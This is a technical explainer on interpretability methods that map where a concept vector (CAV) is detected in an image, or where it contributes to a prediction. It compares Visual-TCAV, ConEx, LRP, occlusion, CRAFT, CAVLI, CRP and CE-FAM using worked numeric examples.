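Visual-TCAV draws its maps from image-level examples, which makes it much easier to apply to a new concept. De Santis and colleagues compute a pooled CAV from the difference of means. For each concept, they used 30 pictures from search engines, 120 from a published texture collection or 200 from an image generator, usually with 500 random pictures for comparison. The method works at any convolutional layer that outputs feature maps.

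The raw map is the weighted sum, followed by a step (ReLU) that replaces negative values with zero:

$$M(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i v_i F_i(p)\Big)$$

The "striped" map stays at 3, 4, 7 and 0 because it has no negative values. For a concept with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the sums would be 4, −3, 1 and 0, and the map would be 4, 0, 1 and 0. Positions 2 and 4 would then both be 0, although the activations at position 2 point away from the concept and position 4 has no activation.

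A raw value of 7 means little by itself because the scale depends on the layer and the CAV. Dividing each map by its own maximum would not help, because an image with values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0 would then look the same as the example, and even an image without stripes would have a bright spot.

De Santis and colleagues instead set the scale from the example pictures. They draw a raw map for each one and summarise it with the contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This gives extra weight to high values, so a concept that fills only part of a picture still registers. For 3, 4, 7 and 0 it is 74/14, or about 5.3, compared with an ordinary mean of 3.5. The median over the pictures with the concept is the upper bound $u$, and the median over the pictures without it is the lower bound $\ell$. The final map clips every value to this range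 and rescales it:

$$\hat{M}(p) = \frac{\min(\max(M(p), \ell), u) - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

A value of 1 means the concept is at least as strong at that position as in a typical example image, and 0 means it is no stronger than in a typical random image. Values from different images are therefore comparable, and an image without the concept can have an empty map. The scale works poorly when the layer barely distinguishes the concept, because the two bounds are then almost equal and a tiny difference in activation changes the value from 0 to 1.

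De Santis and colleagues also suggest using the maps to check the CAV itself. If the maps for "striped" highlight grass in many images, the vector probably represents something other than stripes.

### Building the vector from segmented regions

Elisha and colleagues criticise Visual-TCAV for computing its vectors from whole photographs, which mixes the background into the concept. For example, most of a photograph of a bird with a yellow beak shows something other than the beak. Their method, ConEx, automatically finds the region that shows the concept and uses only that region.

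ConEx automatically generates short descriptions for each class, such as "yellow beak". GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that accepts text, then marks the region of each image that matches a description, if any. ConEx keeps concepts that appear in enough of the class's images and whose regions cover enough of the object. To train a concept's CAV, it uses that concept's regions as positive examples and other concepts' regions as negative ones. The resulting CAV represents what separates a beak from a wing, for example, whereas a CAV trained against random photographs could also represent what separates birds from everything else.

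ConEx uses layer-wise masking to process irregular regions with a convolutional network, which takes rectangular images as input. It passes the image and the mask through the network together and, at every layer, keeps only the activations that come from inside the region. If everything outside the region were painted black instead, the network would respond to the sharp outline of the cut-out, and the CAV would partly represent that outline.

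At the edge of the region, a filter still needs values for neighbouring pixels outside it, because each filter covers several pixels. At the first convolutional layer, ConEx fills in these missing neighbours with the average of the nearby pixels inside the region, and repeats this until the filling is wide enough for the filter. It does not do this in later layers, where filling would let information from the surroundings leak in.

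The difference of means, the averaging over positions, the weighted sum and the ReLU are then the same as in Visual-TCAV. The scale is different. ConEx applies the pooled CAV to the mean activations of the positive examples, takes the highest value in the resulting map, divides the new image's map by it and caps the result at 1. The table compares the two scales on the four-position example, assuming bounds of 2 and 6 for Visual-TCAV and a divisor of 6 for ConEx:

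| Position | Raw map | Visual-TCAV | ConEx |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (top left) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 (top right) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 (bottom left) | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 (bottom right) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ConEx has no lower bound, so weak responses that also occur in unrelated pictures stay visible. Its divisor, the highest value of the average map, can also be too small. If beaks appear in different places in different photographs, averaging spreads their activations over the grid, and the divisor is lower than the highest value in most individual maps. More positions then reach the cap of 1, where strong and very strong detections look the same.

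Elisha and colleagues draw maps only for convolutional networks. They build CAVs for vision transformers as well, but leave localisation there to future work.

### What pooling discards

All the maps described so far use the same weights at every position, which suits a concept such as "striped" that can occur anywhere in an image.

For some concepts, though, location is part of the meaning. A CAV for "horizon" with separate weights for each position might give a channel that responds to bright areas a weight of 1 in the top half of the grid and −1 in the bottom half. These weights average to zero, so the pooled CAV gives the channel no weight. Pooling removes concepts such as "on the left" for the same reason.

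The weighted sum also uses the activations from only one position at a time, so it can't be used to detect a face from an eye at one position and a mouth at another unless the layer has already combined them into the activations of a single position. Schwalbe describes a variant of Net2Vec that takes a small window of neighbouring positions as input, which provides some of the missing context.

Averaging also makes small objects hard to learn from image-level examples. If a channel has an activation of 5 at one position of a 14 × 14 grid and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 5 but its average is only 0.026, which the background can easily outweigh. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasonable alternative, taking the maximum over positions before training CAVs for things such as rulers and plasters in medical images. However, the image's concept score then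 depends only on each channel's strongest position, so it is no longer the average of a map, and a picture with one stripe can score the same as a picture full of them.

### Resolution and depth

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a layer with a 14 × 14 grid gives one value for each block of 16 × 16 pixels. With a 7 × 7 grid, each value covers 32 × 32 pixels, which is larger than a zebra's eye in most photographs. Software usually enlarges the map smoothly to the size of the image before overlaying it, which makes the edges look precise but adds no information.

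An earlier layer has a finer grid, but it may not represent the concept well enough. Fong and Vedaldi found that predicted masks generally improved with depth, except for colours. Masks often failed for very small objects, which covered less than 1% of the image on average, especially in the later layers. The last layer of GoogLeNet, with a 7 × 7 grid, produced worse masks than a 14 × 14 layer of VGG16, but an earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 × 14 grid did better than VGG16. This suggests that the coarse grid was the main problem.

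The best layer for locating a concept also varies between concepts in the same kind of network. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues inserted two artificial marks into medical images. Middle layers were better for locating a timestamp, and earlier layers for locating a black circle like the one around a microscope's field of view. The layer that best identified which images contained a mark did not always locate the mark best. Choosing a layer by the accuracy of the concept classifier may therefore produce a poor map.

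Even the correct grid position gives only an approximate location, because the value at a position in a deep layer depends on a patch of the image that extends well beyond that position's own square. A high value in the top left may come from stripes somewhat further down or to the right.

### Tracing the concept score back to pixels

Tracing maps the concept to the image's pixels instead of the grid, and it doesn't require a pooled CAV. The linear classifier behind a CAV gives the whole image a concept score, $v_C \cdot f_l(x) + b$. Attaching this classifier to the first $l$ layers produces a network whose only output is that score. Any pixel attribution method can then explain the score, just as it would explain a class logit.

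*Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) introduced two versions of this idea. The occlusion version covers part of the image with a 30 × 30 pixel black square, runs the network up to layer $l$ and records how the concept score changes. It repeats this, moving the square 10 pixels at a time, until it has covered the whole image. A 224 × 224 image takes about 400 runs. Smaller squares and steps would give a finer map but take longer.

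In the four-position example, suppose that each position depends only on its own quarter of the image and that covering a quarter sets that position's activations to zero. The concept score, ignoring the intercept, is 3.5. Covering the four quarters in turn lowers it by 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 0, which are the values of the projected map divided by four. Covering and projection therefore give the same map, up to that factor. In a real network the maps can differ, because positions depend on overlapping areas and a black square produces activations of its own.

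The gradient version is faster. It first selects the activations that matter most to the concept, using the 90th percentile of the CAV's weights as the cutoff. It then calculates how sensitive these activations are to each pixel. These gradients tend to be noisy, so Lucieri and colleagues add random noise to the image 15 times and combine the results, either by averaging the squares of the gradients (SmoothGrad-squared) or by taking their variance (VarGrad).

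SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad can give quite different maps. If the gradient at a pixel is 2 in all 15 noisy copies, SmoothGrad-squared gives 4 and VarGrad gives 0. If it is 2 in about half of the copies and −2 in the others, both give about 4. VarGrad therefore highlights pixels whose effect varies with the noise. Neither method distinguishes pixels that strengthen the concept from pixels that weaken it, because squares and variances are never negative. The CAV has a limited role, since its weights select the activations but do not appear in the gradient formula that follows.

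Lucieri and colleagues tested both versions on artificial images that imitate some of the difficulties of diagnosing skin lesions. Each image has a large shape on a black background, with small semi-transparent shapes such as stars and ellipses inside it. The concepts are the small shapes, which can overlap. The gradient maps were sparse and scattered, often marked the wrong shapes as well, and failed on almost every image for some concepts. The occlusion maps were much clearer, could separate overlapping shapes, and matched the true locations better in all three networks.

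The black background probably helped the occlusion version, because a black square looks like empty space against it. In an ordinary photograph, the square would add a new object with sharp edges. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that covering parts of an image can distort the score, and suggest filling the covered area with plausible content instead.

They also applied the maps to photographs of faces, using a network that classifies gender. The occlusion map for "lipstick" marked the lips, while the gradient map often included the cheeks. For "bald", the occlusion map marked the forehead and the bald area almost perfectly, although it sometimes marked hats too. The gradient map for "bald" consistently failed. The map for "sideburns" marked beards in general and never picked out sideburns. The concept classifier was over 80% accurate for each kind of facial hair, so its accuracy alone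 would not have revealed this problem.

### Relevance propagation from a CAV

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) normally begins with the score of a class. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, begin it at layer $l$ with the concept score instead. They multiply each activation by its weight in the CAV and use the products as the starting relevance:

$$R_l(x) = f_l(x) \circ v_C$$

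where $\circ$ means that each activation is multiplied by the weight in the same place. The products add up to $f_l(x) \cdot v_C$, so this is the same as explaining the output of the linear classifier without its intercept. From there, the ordinary LRP rules carry the relevance back to the pixels.

In the four-position example, the starting relevance at position 3 is 3 for channel 1 and 4 for channel 2. Adding the channels at each position gives 3, 4, 7 and 0, which is the projected map. The LRP heatmap therefore starts from the same numbers as projection and redistributes them over the pixels that produced them. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, while occlusion needs hundreds of runs.

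How the relevance spreads depends on the rule. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 8. The proportional rule gives them 12 and −4. The gamma rule, which Anders, Weber and colleagues describe in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), increases the weight of positive connections. With gamma set to 1, the contributions count as 6 and −1, so the inputs receive 9.6 and −1.6. Both results add up to 8, but the gamma rule produces smaller opposing values, which makes the heatmap less noisy.

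Pahde and colleagues use these heatmaps to find data artifacts, which are features unrelated to the task that happen to accompany one of the classes. Examples in skin-cancer images include plasters, rulers and marks from a dermatologist's pen. They also found that a network estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands used the letter "L", a lead marker that shows which hand it is. The images had been scaled so that all hands were about the same size, which made the marker look larger beside a small child's hand, so the network could use the marker's size to estimate age.

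A thresholding technique converts the heatmap into a mask, so people don't have to outline every artifact by hand. Otsu's method, for example, picks the cutoff that best separates the heatmap's values into a high group and a low group. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues used such masks to cut the artifacts out and paste them into clean images, to see whether the network's accuracy fell. They also used the masks during further training to penalise the network for relying on the marked pixels.

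A heatmap alone doesn't establish that the artifact is present, because Otsu's method divides the values of any heatmap into two groups, even when the image is clean. The 2025 procedure reduces this problem by ranking images by concept score and having a person check the high-scoring ones. A mask cannot represent artifacts that have no location, such as a slight change in brightness across the whole image.

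### Tracing concepts that a method has discovered

Tracing also works when the concept comes from an algorithm instead of a set of labelled examples. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) cuts images into crops and applies non-negative matrix factorisation to the crops' activations. This produces a small bank of concept vectors and describes each crop as a sum of them with non-negative coefficients. A person then names each concept by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients for it.

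To draw a map for a new image, CRAFT finds the coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activations, then traces one coefficient back to the pixels. Gradient methods require the coefficient's derivative with respect to the activations, but the coefficient is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. Fel and colleagues find the derivative by implicit differentiation, which uses the conditions that any solution must satisfy. Occlusion doesn't need gradients because it can rerun the optimisation for each altered image.

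A coefficient differs from a projection because the coefficients for all concepts in the bank are fitted together to the same activations. Suppose the bank contains "striped", with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on channels 1 and 2, and another concept that consists only of channel 1. A crop with activations of 5 and 0 has a projection of 3 on "striped", but its coefficient for "striped" is 0 because the other concept alone reproduces the activations. Maps of coefficients can separate related concepts better than maps of projections, but they change whenever the bank does.

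In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A normal heatmap showed which pixels were important but not why they led the network to predict a shovel. The maps from CRAFT separated two concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpreted as dirt and the trousers people wear to clear snow.

CRAFT can also split concepts that merge in deep layers. If a concept is too mixed to name, the method takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In a study, participants chose the resulting sub-concept over the original as the better match for a given crop about 75% of the time.

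### A detector that responds only to borders

Suppose a person marks a disc in an image as the concept, but the network recognises discs only by their outline. At layer $l$, the relevant channel is active along the edge of the disc and inactive in the middle.

A projected map from a layer with a fine grid will show a ring. On a square object that covers 10 × 10 positions, for example, a border one position wide has 36 positions, so the map would miss 64% of the object. In a deeper layer, the hole may disappear because a position in the middle of the object can draw on an area large enough to include the edge. This map would cover the whole object and match the person's outline better, even though the network still doesn't use the interior.

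Tracing the score with LRP should also produce a ring, but a thinner one, because LRP can follow the relevance down to the pixels of the edge. Occlusion gives a less predictable result. A 30 × 30 square entirely inside a large disc hides nothing that the detector uses, so the score should stay the same, though it could rise because the square adds new edges. Every square that touches the disc's edge lowers the score, and the map assigns that drop to all the pixels under the square. If the map averages the drops over all the squares that cover a pixel, the ring can extend up to 30 pixels inwards, and a disc less than about 60 pixels across will look completely filled.

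Pahde and colleagues (2025) inserted an artificial black circle into skin images, so they knew exactly which pixels it covered. In every network they tested, the LRP heatmaps concentrated on the circle's border, and their overlap with its full area was consistently low. They attribute this to a difference between the network's version of the concept and the human one.

A heatmap can also be hollow because many attribution methods respond strongly to edges, where pixel values change sharply, and may miss a uniform interior that the network does use. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by repainting the interior without changing the border and recalculating the concept score. If the score stays the same, the detector probably ignores the interior and the ring is accurate. If the score falls, the interior mattered and the heatmap failed to show it.

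## Maps of where a concept counts toward a prediction

A contribution map shows how much a concept at each place in an image adds to the score of one class. Like a concept map, it uses the CAV and the activations at layer $l$, but it also uses the later layers, which determine whether an activation affects the prediction.

The usual way to map where a concept counts toward a prediction is to multiply a concept map by an ordinary attribution for the class. This works well when different concepts appear in different places and much less well when they overlap.

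### Detecting a concept without using it

Suppose the four-position network has a third channel that responds to grass and has zero weight in the zebra logit. If a photograph has grass along the bottom, the concept map for "grass" is bright there, but the contribution map for "zebra" is zero everywhere because removing the grass leaves the logit at 2.5. If the same channel has a weight of 3 in the logit for "buffalo", the same grass contributes strongly to that class.

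Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found a similar case in a real network, a VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs. Four of its channels respond to keys and buttons. Given a photograph of a remote control, all four were active in roughly the same part of the image, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that their contributions to the "remote control" score differed. The two channels that prefer round buttons had mostly positive relevance, a channel that prefers laptop keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. On a photograph of a laptop, the first three changed sign, and the fourth, which mattered for the class "typewriter keyboard", again had little or no relevance.

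Maps of the four channels' activations would look much alike, even though the channels differed in whether they supported the class, opposed it or had no effect. These were single channels, not CAVs, but a CAV is a weighted combination of channels, so its concept map also doesn't show whether the concept supports the class, opposes it or has no effect.

### CAVLI: comparing two heatmaps

One way to connect detection with contribution is to draw a heatmap for each and check whether they match. Shukla, Bharati and Turk, in *CAVLI* (2023), do this with LIME, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. Their method has five steps:

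1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of superpixels in each.
3. Record the class output for every copy, and fit a linear model that predicts it from which superpixels are visible. The model's coefficients $\beta$ are the class weights of the superpixels.
4. Fit a second linear model in the same way to a measurement of the concept. Its coefficients $\alpha$ form the concept heatmap.
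5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and multiply it by the conceptual sensitivity of the original image.

The result is the Concept Dependency Score (CDS):

$$\mathrm{CDS}(x) = \mathrm{corr}(\alpha, \beta) \times S_{C,k,l}(x)$$

In the four-position example, suppose each quarter of the image is a superpixel and hiding it sets its activations to zero. The class coefficients are 2.5, −1.25, 1.25 and 0. If the concept measurement is the dot product of the average activations with the CAV, the concept coefficients are 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.18 and the sensitivity is 0.4, so the CDS is 0.07. The score is low mainly because the top left has the largest class coefficient but only moderate stripes, while the top right has more stripes but a negative class coefficient.

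It isn't entirely clear what the concept measurement should be. Shukla and colleagues describe it as the similarity between the activations and the concept, as the example does, but their formula is the conceptual sensitivity, which depends on the gradient of the class output. The difference matters for their ImageNet experiments, which they ran at the penultimate layer. If the output is the logit, the sensitivity at that layer is the same for every copy of the image, so all the concept coefficients are zero and the correlation is undefined.

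Correlation also ignores the size of the concept coefficients. If those in the example were a thousand times smaller, the correlation would still be 0.18, so an image with almost no stripes could have the same overlap as one full of them. Multiplying by the sensitivity doesn't correct this, since the sensitivity doesn't directly measure how much of the concept is present. The product can also have a misleading sign. A correlation of −0.5 and a sensitivity of −0.4 give a CDS of +0.2, even though the concept opposes the class and appears mostly where the evidence for the class is weak.

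The published results are also hard to interpret, because the text and the table disagree. Shukla and colleagues averaged the CDS over 100 zebra photographs for each of three networks. They write that stripes scored highest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and that grassland was more strongly associated with zebras in the Inception network. Their table ranks the two concepts the other way around in all three networks, with stripes at 0.17, 0.23 and 0.45 and grassland at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.21. Either way, grassland scored higher than stripes in at least one network.

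A high score for grassland could mean that the network uses the background as a shortcut. Shukla and colleagues suggest using their heatmaps to find such shortcuts, with buffalo and grassland as the example. The score could also be high because a superpixel contains both a buffalo's legs and the grass around them. Such a superpixel can score highly on both heatmaps even if the network uses only the legs.

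### How Visual-TCAV calculates a contribution

Visual-TCAV works with the individual activations of a layer, so it can distinguish channels that are active in the same place. De Santis and colleagues calculate a contribution from integrated gradients (IG) as follows:

1. Calculate the IG attribution of every activation to the class logit, with all activations at zero as the baseline.
2. Set the negative attributions to zero.
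3. Rescale the positive attributions so that they sum to $\Delta\hat{z}_k$. This is the increase in the class's logit over the baseline, divided by the largest increase for any class. It is 1 for the class whose logit increases most and 0.5 for a class with half that increase.
4. Set the negative weights of the pooled CAV to zero and divide the others by the largest, so that the channel most closely aligned with the concept has a weight of 1.
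5. At each position, multiply the rescaled attributions by the channel weights and add them up.
6. Multiply the result at each position by the normalised concept map.

With $\hat{v}_i$ for the channel weights, $\hat{A}_i(p)$ for the rescaled attributions and $\hat{M}(p)$ for the concept map, the contribution map is

$$a(p) = \hat{M}(p) \sum_i \hat{v}_i\, \hat{A}_i(p)$$

The sum of the map over all positions is the concept contribution for the image.

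In the four-position example, the logit averages over the positions, so one unit of activation in channel 1 adds 0.5 to it and one unit in channel 2 subtracts 0.25. An activation of 5 therefore has an attribution of 2.5 in channel 1 and −1.25 in channel 2. The only positive attributions are the two 2.5s in channel 1, at positions 1 and 3. If "zebra" is the top-scoring class, these are scaled to sum to 1, so each becomes 0.5.

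Dividing the CAV weights of 0.6 and 0.8 by the larger one gives 0.75 and 1. Positions 1 and 3 then each have a value of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the other two positions have 0. With bounds of 0 and 7, the concept map is 0.43, 0.57, 1 and 0. Multiplying the two sets of values position by position gives a final map of 0.16, 0, 0.375 and 0, which sums to a concept contribution of about 0.54.

The score measures how much of the supporting evidence fits the concept and ignores how much evidence opposes the class. A score of 0.54 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 54% of the zebra logit. The two positive attributions add up to 5, twice the logit, because channel 2 subtracts 2.5. If channel 2 had a weight of −1.9 instead of −1, the logit would fall from 2.5 to 0.25, but the score for "striped" would still be 0.54, provided "zebra" remained the top class.

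De Santis and colleagues examined a photograph of an ox that a network had labelled a dalmatian. By their measure, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. This is good evidence that channels associated with spots supported the mistake, but it doesn't mean that the logit would have halved without the spots.

The choice of baseline made little difference to Visual-TCAV's scores in tests by De Santis and colleagues, although it makes a large difference for integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). They replaced the zero baseline with the average feature maps of random images, and then with random noise, for five concept-class pairs at seven layers in each of three networks. The scores changed by less than 0.03 on average in every network, and the ranking of the images stayed almost the same. They didn't test baselines that depend on the image being explained,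 such as maximum entropy.

The number of steps in the integral matters even less. With 20 steps instead of 300, the average change was below 0.002, and the calculation for one concept and class in ResNet50V2 took a little over two minutes instead of six and a half.

### Why two methods disagree about the same stripes

ICS can also produce a contribution map. In the four-position example with a zero baseline, the displacement along the CAV is the average of the projected map (3, 4, 7 and 0), so each position contributes a quarter of its value. Multiplying these quarters by the sensitivity of 0.4 gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0, which add up to the ICS of 1.4.

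| Position | Concept map | Visual-TCAV | ICS by position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (top left) | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 2 (top right) | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 (bottom left) | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.70 |
| 4 (bottom right) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 0.54 | 1.40 |

The Visual-TCAV and ICS totals are on different scales, but their patterns should be comparable. They differ most at position 2, where the concept is stronger than at position 1. Visual-TCAV gives position 2 a value of zero, while ICS gives it a higher value than position 1.

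Only channel 2 is active at position 2. Visual-TCAV first calculates that channel's attribution for the zebra class, which is negative because channel 2 lowers the zebra logit. The second step sets this attribution to zero. The concept's strength at position 2 is then multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the result.

ICS treats the concept as a fixed mixture of the two channels. One unit of "striped" consists of 0.6 units of channel 1, which raises the logit, and 0.8 units of channel 2, which lowers it. Together they raise the logit. Position 2 has four units of "striped" by projection, so ICS credits it with four times this combined effect, including the part from channel 1, which is not active there.

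Which one is right depends on what "removing the stripes" at position 2 means. Subtracting four units of the CAV changes the activations from (0, 5) to (−2.4, 1.8), and the logit falls by 0.4, as ICS predicts. But if the layer can't have negative activations, the −2.4 becomes 0, so only channel 2 changes and the logit rises by 0.8. Setting the whole position to zero raises it by 1.25. For any change that the layer could represent, the activity at position 2 counts against "zebra". A value of zero is therefore closer to the truth than +0.4, but it doesn't distinguish position 2 from position 4, which also gets zero because nothing is active there.

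At this layer, ICS also gives very little information about location. The sensitivity is 0.4 at every position, so the ICS map is the concept map multiplied by a constant. Computing the map for another class could change its overall size and sign but not its pattern. Earlier layers don't have this restriction, because the gradients there can differ between positions.

Visual-TCAV has a related restriction at the last convolutional layer of networks that end with an average over positions and a single linear layer. Two positions with identical activations there have identical attributions. If a zebra stands on a striped rug and both produce the same activations, the stripes of both count equally toward "zebra". The map can separate them only if their activations differ, for example because the channels also respond to fur or to the rug's fringe. An earlier layer may therefore be more informative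 about location.

### How ConEx combines relevance and masking

ConEx also multiplies a concept map by an attribution for the class, but the attribution comes from LRP. If $R_i(p)$ is the relevance of channel $i$ at position $p$ for the chosen class, Elisha and colleagues define the concept importance map as

$$I_C(p) = \hat{M}(p) \sum_i \max(v_i, 0)\, R_i(p)$$

The formula keeps negative relevance, unlike Visual-TCAV. In the four-position example, LRP and IG give each activation the same value, because the rest of the network only averages and adds. The channel-weighted relevance is 1.5, −1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying it by the earlier concept map gives 0.64, −0.57, 0.50 and 0.

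Position 2 now has a negative value, which correctly indicates that its activity counts against the class. Position 1 now has a higher value than position 3, although the concept is less than half as strong at position 1, because channel 2 cancels much of the support at position 3.

The next step tests how much the concept matters to the prediction. ConEx finds the region where the concept map is above its own average, sets that part of the image to zero and runs the network again. The concept's weight is the relative drop in the class probability:

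$$w_C = \frac{P_k(x) - P_k(x \setminus C)}{P_k(x)}$$

where $P_k(x \setminus C)$ is the probability with the region hidden. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If hiding the region lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight is 0.33. ConEx multiplies each concept's importance map by its weight and adds the maps of all the concepts associated with the class, which gives a single heatmap for the prediction.

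This weight can be misleading even in a simple case. The average of the concept map in the example is 0.5, so ConEx hides positions 2 and 3. Assuming again that hiding a quarter sets its activations to zero, hiding position 2 raises the logit by 1.25 and hiding position 3 lowers it by 1.25, so the logit stays at 2.5. If the probability depends only on this class output, the weight of "striped" is zero, and the concept disappears from the final heatmap. This happens even though the importance map shows clear support at two positions and opposition at a third, because ConEx gives the whole region a single weight.

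The final map can also make places that opposed the class appear to support it. If hiding the region raises the probability, the weight is negative, and as the formula is written, multiplying it by negative relevance gives a positive value. Looking at the importance map and the weight separately is safer than looking only at their product.

Hiding a region in black also adds edges to the image, a side effect ConEx avoids when it builds its CAVs. For the masking step, Elisha and colleagues also tried random noise, blurring and patches from other images. They report that the relative results of the methods they compared varied by less than 2% between these choices. This suggests that the type of fill makes little difference on average, though it could still matter for a particular image.

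### When two concepts are in the same place

Visual-TCAV and ConEx both assume that where the network detects a concept, the relevance at that location belongs to the concept. The channel weights make this assumption more reasonable, because relevance counts only if it comes from channels associated with the concept. The concept map then removes relevance from places where the concept is absent. For example, if a channel that responds mainly to a golf ball has a small weight in the CAV for "grass", the map prevents the ball from adding to the score for grass.

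Concept maps can't separate two concepts that occupy the same pixels. For example, the maps for a golf ball's dimples and its roundness both mark the ball. De Santis and colleagues argue that Visual-TCAV can still distinguish the two concepts, while an ordinary heatmap only shows that the ball matters. Their argument relies entirely on the channel weights.

An invented case shows when this works. At one position on the ball, a first channel responds to dimples, a second to round outlines and a third to both. The channel weights are 1, 0 and 0.8 for "dimples" and 0, 1 and 0.8 for "round", and both concept maps have a value of 1. The table compares two networks that divide their attribution differently between the channels:

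| Network | Share of dimples channel | Share of roundness channel | Share of common channel | Score for "dimples" | Score for "round" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly separate channels | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Mostly a common channel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first network, the method correctly identifies dimples as the more important concept. In the second, each concept receives most of the credit for the common channel, so their scores add up to 1.48, although there was only 1 to distribute. The scores depend only on how active the common channel is, so they would be the same even if dimples caused almost all of its activity on this ball.

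De Santis and colleagues say that the scores are not additive and that readers shouldn't treat them as a decomposition of the prediction. Concepts can be related, as a wheel is part of a car, so the same evidence may reasonably count toward both. For the same reason, they don't claim that a set of tested concepts covers everything the network uses.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that the scores add up to more than 1, but it doesn't show whether the 0.74 for "round" has anything to do with roundness. Testing that would require changing one concept while keeping the other, for instance by comparing the ball with a smooth ball of the same size. Without such a test, a high score for one of two overlapping concepts is only evidence that the network used something the two have in common.

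ConEx has the same difficulty with its channel weights, and the masking step makes it worse. Hiding the ball removes the dimples and the roundness together. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, both concepts receive a weight of 0.67, even if only one of them mattered. Elisha and colleagues clip the combined map where several concepts overlap so the values don't become too large. This limits the brightness of the overlap but doesn't divide the credit between the concepts.

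Multiplication also exaggerates differences in strength. In the four-position network, doubling the activations at one position doubles both the concept map and the relevance there. The value in ConEx's importance map therefore quadruples, as long as the concept map stays within its cap of 1. A faint stripe can look unimportant next to a strong one, even if the logit responds to each in proportion to its strength.

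### Following the relevance of chosen channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) avoids multiplying two maps. Achtibat and colleagues start LRP from the class output and pass the relevance back to a chosen layer. There they keep the relevance of one or a few channels, set the rest to zero and continue to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the class output through those channels. Starting LRP at a CAV instead explains the concept score, which doesn't involve a class.

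In the four-position example, keeping channel 1 gives 2.5, 0, 2.5 and 0, for a total of 5. Keeping channel 2 gives 0, −1.25, −1.25 and 0, for a total of −2.5. The totals add up to the logit of 2.5. CRP scores are additive because each unit of relevance in the layer belongs to exactly one channel. CAVs for overlapping concepts share channels, so they don't divide the relevance in this way.

The disadvantage is that the analyst no longer chooses the concept. A channel has no name, so a person has to work out what it represents by looking at examples. Achtibat and colleagues select the images in which the channel was most relevant to a class, rather than the usual images, in which it was most active. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, they identified channels that they interpreted from such examples as dots, a red spot and black eyes. The dots contributed most.

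A channel may also not correspond to a single concept. One channel in their VGG-16 responds to thin white strokes. For "safe", "whistle" and several other classes, the network used this channel to recognise watermarks printed on the training photographs. It used the same channel to recognise whiskers for "puma" and the web for "spiderweb". The channel's contribution is well defined in each case, but calling it the contribution of "watermark" would be wrong for the puma.

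*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) uses named concepts and measures their contribution to a prediction by changing the network's activations. It trains an additional branch that converts the classifier's activations into the format of CLIP, a model that rates how well images and texts match. The branch can then score any concept from its name, without example pictures. To find a concept's region, the method sums the feature maps, weighting each channel by its gradient, which measures how much the channel affects the concept score.

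To compute the concept contribution, the method ranks a layer's channels by their importance to the concept. It then replaces the most important ones, for example the top 20, one at a time with the average value over all channels, and records how far the class probability falls. The contribution is the area under the curve of these drops, and it is negative if the probability rises. The result depends on the replacement value. In the four-position example, both channels already have the average value of 2.5, so replacing them changes nothing and every concept would have a contribution of zero. This exact case is unlikely with hundreds of channels, but a channel close to the average will still appear less important than it is.

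Replacing a channel's average changes its effect over the whole image, not just in the highlighted region. In the example of the zebra on the rug, the contribution of "striped" would include the stripes on both the animal and the rug, regardless of which stripes the region map marks. CE-FAM therefore provides a location and a contribution for each concept, but not a map of where that contribution comes from.

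In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the patches corresponding to yellow, the network gave the correct label. This result supports the explanation for that photograph more directly than the score alone, but they acknowledge that there is no ground truth to compare such scores with.

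## Concept maps over words and image patches

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models and many image models, keeps one vector of activations for each token. A token is a piece of a word or a patch of an image. A concept map for a transformer gives each token a score and colours the word or patch according to its score.

The projection is as simple to calculate as in a convolutional network, but the result is harder to interpret. Tokens exchange information at every layer, so a coloured word's score may come from a different word.

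### Scoring each token

The analyst runs the text or image through the model up to layer $l$, takes the vector $z_i$ of each token and projects it onto the CAV:

$$s_i = z_i \cdot v_C$$

This is the projected map with tokens in place of grid positions. When a word spans several tokens, the analyst has to combine their scores, for example by keeping the highest.

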